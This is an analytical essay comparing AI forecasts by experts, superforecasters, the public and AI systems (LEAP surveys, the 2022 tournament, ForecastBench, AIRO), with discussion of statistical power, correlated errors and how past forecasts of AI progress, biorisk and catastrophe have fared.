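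The percentages are shares of forecasts, and one question can supply many forecasts. The 26% is 18 forecasts, and the 4% is 3. Driverless cars account for 6 of the 18, and the 2040 drug question accounts for all 3. If LEAP had asked about driverless cars at one date instead of two, the overall rate of agreement would look slightly higher.

If the two groups had the same views, three or four of the 68 results would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. There were 21, and in 18 of them the experts expected more progress. The average difference was small, with a delta of about 0.1 across all the forecasts, which means that a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

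### The 2026 surveys

Later surveys found more agreement, and on several questions the superforecasters now expected faster change. The table gives medians from three of these surveys. The data-centre question is from late 2025 and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The others come from the spring 2026 timelines survey and the same institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

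| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW |
| Chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Chance that the US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

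AGI here means a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when over half of LEAP's panellists agree that such a system exists. A major harm event is one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

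The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of that, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if so, gives AGI by 2050 a 40% chance overall. Their overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. Similarly, both groups give a major harm event a 50% chance of happening by 2035, assuming one happens by 2050. The typical overall chance of an event by 2035 is therefore about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

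The two groups' median dates for AGI are three years apart, but the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 2039 and 2065. Someone with these percentiles puts a probability of only about 7% on AGI arriving between the two medians. The agreement shows that the groups' central estimates are close, but a typical member of either group would still expect their estimate to be off by many years.

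Forecasts of AI's overall impact by 2040 come closest to having equal distributions. Panellists spread 100% over a scale on which Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 10 ranks with the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages:

| Impact of AI by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or below | 30% | 34.5% |
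| Level 8 | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9 | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

Even this match is between averages, which cannot show whether a group's members are individually unsure or divided. Individual answers matched less closely. Among panellists who answered the question both times LEAP asked it, 53% of experts thought Level 8 was the most likely outcome, compared with 43% of superforecasters.

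The groups also agreed more about the size of AI's impact than about whether it would be good. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. About two-thirds of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but only half of superforecasters did.

### Failing to find a difference

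A test can miss a real difference because it has too little data. LEAP's results on drug sales in 2027 show why this matters. The survey had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. For the groups' 75th percentiles, the delta between experts and superforecasters was 0.14 and not significant (p = 0.09). The delta between experts and the public was smaller, 0.09 in size, but significant (p = 0.018).

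If two groups of sizes *m* and *n* have the same views, and few forecasts are tied, delta has a standard deviation of about √((m + n + 1)/(3mn)). For the experts and superforecasters, this is 0.083, so delta must be about twice that, or 0.16, to reach significance. For the experts and the public, a delta of 0.08 is enough. The groups' sizes therefore partly explain why experts were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on 69% of LEAP's forecasts, but from the public on only 9%.

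To put the same problem in percentage points, suppose that in the hypothetical survey of 231 experts and 55 superforecasters, each group's central estimates have an interquartile range of 20 points. If the estimates follow a normal curve, their standard deviation is 20/1.35, or 14.8 points. The standard error of a median, which is how much it typically varies from one sample to the next, is then about 1.25 × 14.8/√n, or 1.2 points for the experts and 2.5 for the superforecasters.

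The standard error of the gap between the medians is √(1.2² + 2.5²), or 2.8 points. The observed gap must be at least about twice that, or 5.5 points, to be significant. If the true medians were 15% and 20%, a comparison of medians would miss the difference more than half the time. The Mann–Whitney test is more sensitive under these assumptions but would still miss the difference about four times in ten.

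Most of this imprecision comes from the superforecasters, the smaller group. Doubling their number would reduce the standard error of the gap from 2.8 to 2.1 points, while doubling the number of experts would reduce it to only 2.6.

With smaller panels, a test can fail to find a significant difference even when the medians are very far apart, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the groups agree. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 experts what percentage of beginners would complete a set of laboratory tasks with help from AI. The superforecasters' median was 16% and the experts' was 40%, yet a test of the difference between the groups gave a p-value of 0.24.

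Researchers who want to show that two groups agree should choose in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within that limit. If the two medians in the hypothetical survey were identical, the 95% interval would run from about −5.5 to 5.5 points. That would be good evidence against a gap of 10 points, but it would not rule out a gap of 5 points.

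### Equal medians with different tails

The Mann–Whitney test is also largely insensitive to differences in spread. Suppose all the experts give answers between 20% and 30%, while half of the superforecasters answer below 10% and the other half above 40%. The expert's answer is higher in exactly half of the expert–superforecaster pairs, so delta is zero and the test would find no difference, even though the experts roughly agree and the superforecasters are split.

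A typical member's probabilities can hide a similar difference. The next example uses two invented groups forecasting US GDP growth to 2030. Each column describes one typical forecaster, who combines a normal curve for growth under rapid AI progress with another for growth under slower progress. The chance of rapid progress and the first group's growth forecast under rapid progress match the economists' forecasts in the survey on AI's economic effects.

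| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 14% | 14% |
| Growth if progress is rapid (standard deviation) | 3.3% (1.7) | 9% (3) |
| Growth otherwise (standard deviation) | 2.4% (1.2) | 2.3% (1.2) |
| Overall 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | 1.6%, 2.5%, 3.4% | 1.6%, 2.5%, 3.6% |
| Overall 90th percentile | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Overall mean | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Chance of growth above 6% | 0.9% | 12% |

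The medians are the same, and the quartiles are so close that a survey like LEAP would probably report full agreement. But Group B thinks an economic boom is about 13 times as likely as Group A does. Group B's members expect high growth only in a scenario they consider 14% likely, so growth in that scenario barely affects their 75th percentile. It does show up in their 90th percentile and in separate forecasts for each scenario.

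Group B's view is not far-fetched, since a quarter of AI experts in the economic survey expected growth of at least 10% in 2050 under rapid progress.

Experts and superforecasters can also agree about moderate harm but disagree about extreme harm, so a close match at one level of severity is no reason to expect a match at another. The 62% and 70% in the 2026 survey are chances of an event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. But in the 2022 tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, the AI experts' median for 2050 was about seven times the superforecasters'.

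### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two sources is stronger evidence when they are less likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each group has a 70% chance of choosing the right one. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49/0.58, or 84%.

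Now suppose that the two groups tend to make the same mistakes, so that whether one is right has a correlation of 0.8 with whether the other is right. They are then both right 66% of the time and both wrong 26% of the time. When they agree, they have a 72% chance of being right, barely more than one group alone.

The same reasoning applies to numerical forecasts. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single forecast. An average of *k* independent forecasts would have 1/k times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

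k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their forecasts count as 2/1.8, or about 1.1, independent forecasts. Averaging them reduces the typical error by about 5%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent. However many forecasts there are, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, for instance, forecasts from 277 people count as about 3.3 independent forecasts.

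Group forecasts are likely to be much more strongly correlated than individual forecasts. Suppose that 30% of the variance of each person's error is common to everyone in both groups and the rest is personal. Any two people's errors then have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging 277 experts removes nearly all of their personal errors, and averaging 58 superforecasters removes most of theirs, but the common error stays in both averages. The errors of the two averages therefore have a correlation of about 0.98, so the two groups would agree closely even if both were badly wrong.

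That calculation leaves out any errors specific to one group, which would lower the correlation. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, and nobody yet knows the real one for AI forecasts. Estimating it requires comparing the groups' errors on resolved questions. The correlation between their forecasts is not a substitute, because two accurate groups would also give similar forecasts.

Agreement is good evidence against errors that would affect only one group. If experts exaggerated AI's importance because they work on it, or if superforecasters knew too little about the technology to see what is coming, we would expect superforecasters to give clearly later dates for AGI than experts. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, which counts against both suspicions on that question.

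Forecasters' written reasons help show whether they reached the same number independently. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP panellists with similar forecasts often had very different reasons for them. Some thought a speculative bubble was driving high company valuations and rapid data centre construction. Others expected better AI agents to raise companies' revenues sharply without more staff. Forecasts that rest on such different grounds are less likely to share an error, which makes their agreement more informative. But people who agree about 2030 could disagree widely about 2035, because investment may collapse soon after 2030 if the bubble theory is right.

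### What LEAP's two groups share

LEAP's experts and superforecasters see the same survey, with the same background and often the same baseline, so a misleading baseline can distort both groups' forecasts at once. The question about AI-assisted work hours gave a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of a working paper. Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%, the middle of the range in the paper's later version. The median expert's forecast of 18% for 2030 is nine times the baseline that panellists saw, but only about four times the revised one. Someone who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% if the survey had given the later figure.

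The institute could measure this effect by giving randomly chosen panellists a different credible baseline, or none. If their forecasts changed with the baseline, part of the agreement between the groups would come from the survey.

Both groups can also read the same public information. Reasons quoted in the Wave 2 report show how often panellists relied on it:

- On electricity, many panellists started from published projections, such as Boston Consulting Group's estimate that data centres would use 7.5% of US electricity in 2030. The median expert expected AI to use 7%, and the median superforecaster 6%.
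- On the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, those with high forecasts pointed to benchmark scores and to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- They also cited a press interview in which the head of Google DeepMind said that his team was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes.

Experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar chances of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially helping to solve one. The experts' medians were 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. But the experts did not share a settled view, since a quarter of them gave 30% or less for 2040 and another quarter gave 81% or more.

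When there is little to go on, people may also agree because they choose the same default. Two of the world's ten largest economies are now authoritarian by the *Economist*'s index, and both medians for 2040 are about two. LEAP also asked when three companies with at most five employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median years were 2032 for experts, 2033 for superforecasters and 2031 for the public. The public's median is as close to the experts' as the superforecasters' is, so if closeness alone were confirmation, the public's answer would support the experts' forecast just as much.

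The groups may also influence each other. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level of AI's impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Both groups may have learned from the same advances in AI. But LEAP published its first results in November 2025, so the superforecasters could also have seen the experts' higher forecasts and moved towards them. The public, whose forecasts hardly changed, had access to the same results but may have followed them less closely.

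### A case of agreement: AI and biological risk

Specialists and generalists also gave similar answers in a study of whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examined large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The participants were 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Just over half of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

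Participants estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then revised the estimate for 13 hypothetical advances in AI and for several safeguards. The table shows some of the experts' medians.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
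| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected AI systems and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but with groups of 46 and 22, delta would have to reach about 0.3 to be significant. That is nearly as large as the difference on driverless cars in 2030, which was easy to detect with LEAP's bigger panel.

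The difference could be large in practice too, because individual estimates of this risk vary widely. When Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters a similar question later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%, but the quartiles were 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. If the earlier study had the same spread, and the logarithms of the answers were roughly normally distributed, one group's median could be eight times the other's before a test was likely to detect the difference. This is only a rough guide, because the real answers are lopsided.

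An even smaller exercise had the same result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain advances in AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report, and the two groups' medians were similar. With so few people, a Mann–Whitney test would find a difference only if one group were higher in at least 27 of the 30 expert–superforecaster pairs.

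The agreement on biological risk may also be limited to events of this size. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities than biological-risk experts for catastrophe and extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

The two groups that agreed in the 2025 study also made the same error about how soon AI would reach some of the capabilities they were considering. Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

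If people had held to their conditional forecasts, that finding should have pushed the median risk from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Yet the later survey's median was still 0.3%, even though its slightly broader definition also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The participants were not all the same, and some may have decided that the test mattered less than they had thought. They may also have anchored on the first study's published figure of 0.3%. The second 0.3% therefore supports the first less than a fully independent estimate would.

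The later survey also suggests that people can agree on the risk while disagreeing about how it would arise. Its forecasters predicted the results of a trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The median virologist expected 40% of the AI group to complete three core tasks, and the median superforecaster expected 16%; 5% did. But the 15 people with the most accurate predictions gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%.

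Three months later, 65 of the 77 participants answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the interquartile range narrowed substantially. Because participants saw the results and the forecasts together, some of the new consensus may be due to conformity rather than learning.

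## How have the two groups' AI forecasts turned out?

On the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters missed by more. The two groups can therefore agree and still both be wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025 covered nuclear and biological weapons, climate technology and AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

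| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the experts' Brier scores average 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. Someone who had answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

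The experts gave the four results probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the rapid improvement of large language models drove all four, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would.

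The institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in overall accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile. This difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

The superforecasters matched the experts overall, despite doing worse on AI, partly because they did better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made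 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate specialists were different people, but both groups may have been optimistic about the technology they worked on.

Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

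Short-run accuracy did not show whose long-run views to trust, although the organisers had also hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

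Forecasters had trouble with AI benchmarks before the tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a forecasting experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The superforecasters, who worked through the forecasting company Hypermind, made the largest errors. By the second year the researchers' calibration had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

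### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP began in summer 2025, so few of its questions have reached their deadlines. On some questions with later deadlines, AI has already passed the forecast value. Several of the latest values below come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compared forecasts with events in October 2026. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel.

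The brackets show the median 25th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues say the superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to the two mathematics questions.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | Similar | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | 55% (38–70%) | Similar | 94% by September 2026 |
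| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (52–93%) | Similar | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | — | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | About 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Similar | OpenAI published an AI solution in September 2026 |

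**FrontierMath** is a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best AI score was 19% when LEAP wrote its question. For the end of 2025, the experts' forecast had a total S-score penalty of 9.4 across its three percentiles, and the public's had 16.3. A forecast of no progress, with 19% at all three percentiles, would have had a penalty of 32.6.

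Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of them recruited through the website AI Digest, whose median forecast for the same benchmark was closer, at 40%. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Different baselines may explain some of their advantage. Their survey eventually listed a best score of 24%, and each group's median was between 1.6 and 1.7 times the best score listed for that group.

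The 94% score may be higher than the score on the original problems, which LEAP's rule requires as they stood in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a revision in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of problems. Where the official answer is wrong, an AI system can solve the problem correctly and still lose the mark. Under LEAP's rule, the organisers should commission a test on the original problems if they can. LEAP asks for the highest score achieved by each date, so later results cannot lower the answer. The experts' range for 2030 ended at 93%, so even a slightly lower score on the original problems would fall inside it.

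**The METR time horizon** is the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result alone accounted for most of the growth that panellists expected by December. In October, Todd thought a forecast of six hours was on track. If he is right, both groups' medians will be well below the outcome.

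**Revenue** grew faster than almost anyone expected. It reached the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2026 five months early. The AI Digest respondents had also forecast too little a year before, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The total was $30.4 billion. Their survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so they expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Epoch AI later put the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion, from which the same growth would have produced $21.8 billion. Roughly half of the error came from the outdated starting figure and half from underestimating growth.

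For **work hours**, panellists forecast too low a level of AI use but too high a growth rate, so this miss is poor evidence that they underestimated how fast people would adopt AI. The survey's baseline was 2%, so a forecast of 4% meant that use would double. The baseline was later revised to 4.1%, and use actually grew by about 39% from that level. The revised baseline is the middle of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, which makes any growth rate uncertain. Reaching the experts' median of 18% by 2030 would now take growth of about 26% a year.

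**The Millennium Prize Problem** was the biggest surprise. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Little more than a year earlier, the experts had given a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Todd had given 7%. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054.

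LEAP's question will resolve "yes" only if there is a credible report of a solution by the end of 2027 from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems. Todd notes that formal validation of the published solution could take several years. According to LEAP's report on the question, several panellists gave low forecasts because Clay waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. The question doesn't require an award, however, so Clay could still report a solution in time. If it does, the experts' 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81. Otherwise, the same forecast will score 0.01, even though the solution was published more than a year before the deadline.

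These results are weak evidence of which group is better, because the two gave similar answers to most of the questions. The question on driverless ride-hailing in 2027 will be more useful. The experts' percentiles were 2.3%, 7% and 15%, and the superforecasters' were 1%, 2% and 4.2%. The experts will have the better S-score if the share is above about 5.5%, and the superforecasters will if it is lower.

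### How many outcomes fell inside the ranges?

A forecaster's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their stated ranges. For ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile, it should be about half, with a quarter of outcomes below the range and a quarter above.

The experts' typical range for FrontierMath in 2025 barely contained the outcome, and the latest score is above their other two ranges. If the three questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would get one or none inside their ranges half the time, so one out of three is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The public's ranges ended at 35%, 50% and 65%, so all three missed.

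The medians give a slightly larger count. An outcome should be above the median half the time. Five of the numerical forecasts in the table have already been exceeded (three for FrontierMath, one for revenue and one for work hours), and none has clearly turned out too high. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them being exceeded would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But three concern the same benchmark. Counting one result per subject gives three out of three, which has a 1 in 8 chance.

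Even that overstates the evidence, because early counts pick up underestimates first. If a forecast is for the record score in 2030, a higher score in 2026 already shows that the forecast was too low, but we can't tell whether it was too high until 2030. A fair count includes only questions whose deadlines have passed, which in the table are FrontierMath and work hours for 2025. Both outcomes were above the median, and the one with a published range was inside that range.

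Later counts will still need to allow for related questions. If 20 independent questions had resolved, calibrated forecasters would expect 10 outcomes inside their ranges, and anything from 6 to 14 would be unremarkable. But one burst of AI progress can push many outcomes above the forecast ranges together. If hits and misses have a correlation of 0.3 between questions, the 20 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones (20/(1 + 19 × 0.3)). Calibrated forecasters could then easily have nearly all or almost none of the outcomes inside their ranges.

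Coverage also describes individual forecasts, while the ranges above combine the median answers at each percentile. The organisers could check each person's range against each outcome, then average the results. Todd checked one person's five formal forecasts this way. Three outcomes were inside the range or on course to be, and the other two were much higher than expected.

### Forecasts that held up

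Forecasters underestimated some things about AI, but most expected it to have little effect on the wider economy by now, and Todd agrees that there have been no large effects on GDP or employment. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% that recent trends implied, but did not expect large losses in any of the three job categories.

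The economic forecasts have passed only an easy test so far. Most people who expected AI to transform the economy by 2030 did not expect this by 2026, so the absence of large effects fits their view as well. Todd predicted that AI would progress quickly while the economy carried on much as normal "for a while". Spending on AI has also affected growth, which was outside the scope of many forecasts about productivity or jobs. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025.

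The AI Digest respondents were close on several measures of AI capability. They expected a score of 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, and the result was 1.13. Their forecast for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was too high, at 88% compared with a result of 80.9%. Their largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, three times the actual share.

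Experts and superforecasters both expected far more success than occurred in the trial of beginners doing laboratory work with help from AI, but the superforecasters were closer. AI's test scores can rise very quickly, while people take much longer to get practical results from AI. Revenue is an exception, since companies paid for AI sooner than forecasters expected.

### The predictions of company leaders

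The leaders of AI companies made much bolder predictions than LEAP's panel. When Murphy and colleagues compared the two, leaders were predicting AI at or above human level between 2026 and 2029, and most of the experts disagreed. Todd concludes that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well. Experts underestimated the speed of progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more.

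*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply, also did well in Todd's comparison. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as they described. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

This is useful evidence against dismissing company leaders' statements as hype, but it is weaker than a scored tournament. Leaders rarely give probabilities or a rule for deciding whether they were right, so a reviewer has to choose which statements to count and how generously to read them. Todd made those choices knowing what had happened, and he had argued in early 2025 that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. Company leaders also see AI systems before their release, which helps them predict the next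 few months more than the next ten years. If their delays grow in proportion to how far ahead they predict, something they expect in three years could take up to nine.

### AI systems as a third group of forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer far more questions than any panel of people. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that keeps adding new questions, so that AI systems cannot have seen the answers in training. Half of the comparison is based on questions generated from data series, such as economic statistics and share prices, and the other half on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

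AI systems started well behind the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that the systems' Brier scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and estimated that they would match those forecasters in about another year. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though this does not prove that they were equally accurate. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 for the difference, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

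The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It warns that this estimate grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating account for much of superforecasters' accuracy. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but these objections are sound.

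It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly improved on the market prices after an allowance for the number of tests.

Contests against current human forecasters avoid the problem of an old baseline, and they show the gap closing. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which was not a significant difference. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in a season of the Metaculus Cup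 and an AI system came third. By November 2026, Alexander judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems equalled or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

### AI forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that publishes the median of four leading AI systems' probabilities for various disasters. The table compares AIRO's first forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity with people's answers to similar questions.

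| Source | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

AIRO's figures are two to three times the LEAP experts' for 2050 and 2100, and very close to those of the tournament's AI experts. AI systems learn from public text, which includes the tournament's results, and this may partly explain the match. The four systems at launch also came from only two companies, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% with a median of 6%, so at least three of the four were 4.5% or higher. People who use AIRO as a third source beside experts and superforecasters should therefore not count it as four independent opinions, or even as one fully independent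 of the other two groups.

AIRO's main advantage is that it can repeat its questions whenever the news changes and ask many more of them than people would have the patience to answer. For example, it asks each system how the risk would change if AI capabilities six months later were at the 75th percentile of that system's own forecast. On that assumption, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to roughly 0.67%.

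Nobody has yet shown that AI systems are good at such conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that when the institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Causal questions, such as whether a policy would reduce the risk, are harder still, because we can observe only what happened under the policy that was chosen. The institute's researchers plan to study such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on.

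Long-range forecasts are also untested. A system can join ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits forecasts, so its rank can depend on questions that resolve within weeks. Among people in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over about three years was not clearly linked to views on risk by 2100, and there is no evidence yet that the link is stronger for AI systems.

Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

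## How does disagreement differ from the limits of the forecasting models?

Experts, superforecasters and AI forecasting systems have all underestimated AI progress. Disagreement within or between the groups could not reveal this, because it measures only how far apart their forecasts are. Forecasters can all miss in the same direction if they rely on the same forecasting model, meaning the trend, equation, causal story or scenario they derive their forecasts from.

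### Shared and individual error

Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, divide each forecaster's error into a part that everyone has in common and parts that belong to the individual. In simplified form, forecaster i's error is

eᵢ = λ + εᵢ

where λ is the shared error and εᵢ is the individual error. Squaring the errors and averaging them over the group gives

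average squared error = (error of the mean forecast)² + disagreement

where disagreement is the variance of the forecasts. In a large group, individual errors nearly cancel in the mean, so the error that remains there is almost entirely shared, and adding more forecasters would barely reduce it.

Suppose the best AI score on a benchmark is 20% and has been rising by 10 points a year. Ten people extend this trend for two years, with small adjustments, and forecast 37%, 38%, 39%, 39%, 40%, 40%, 41%, 41%, 42% and 43%. The mean forecast is 40%. The table shows the forecasts' errors, in squared percentage points, for three possible outcomes.

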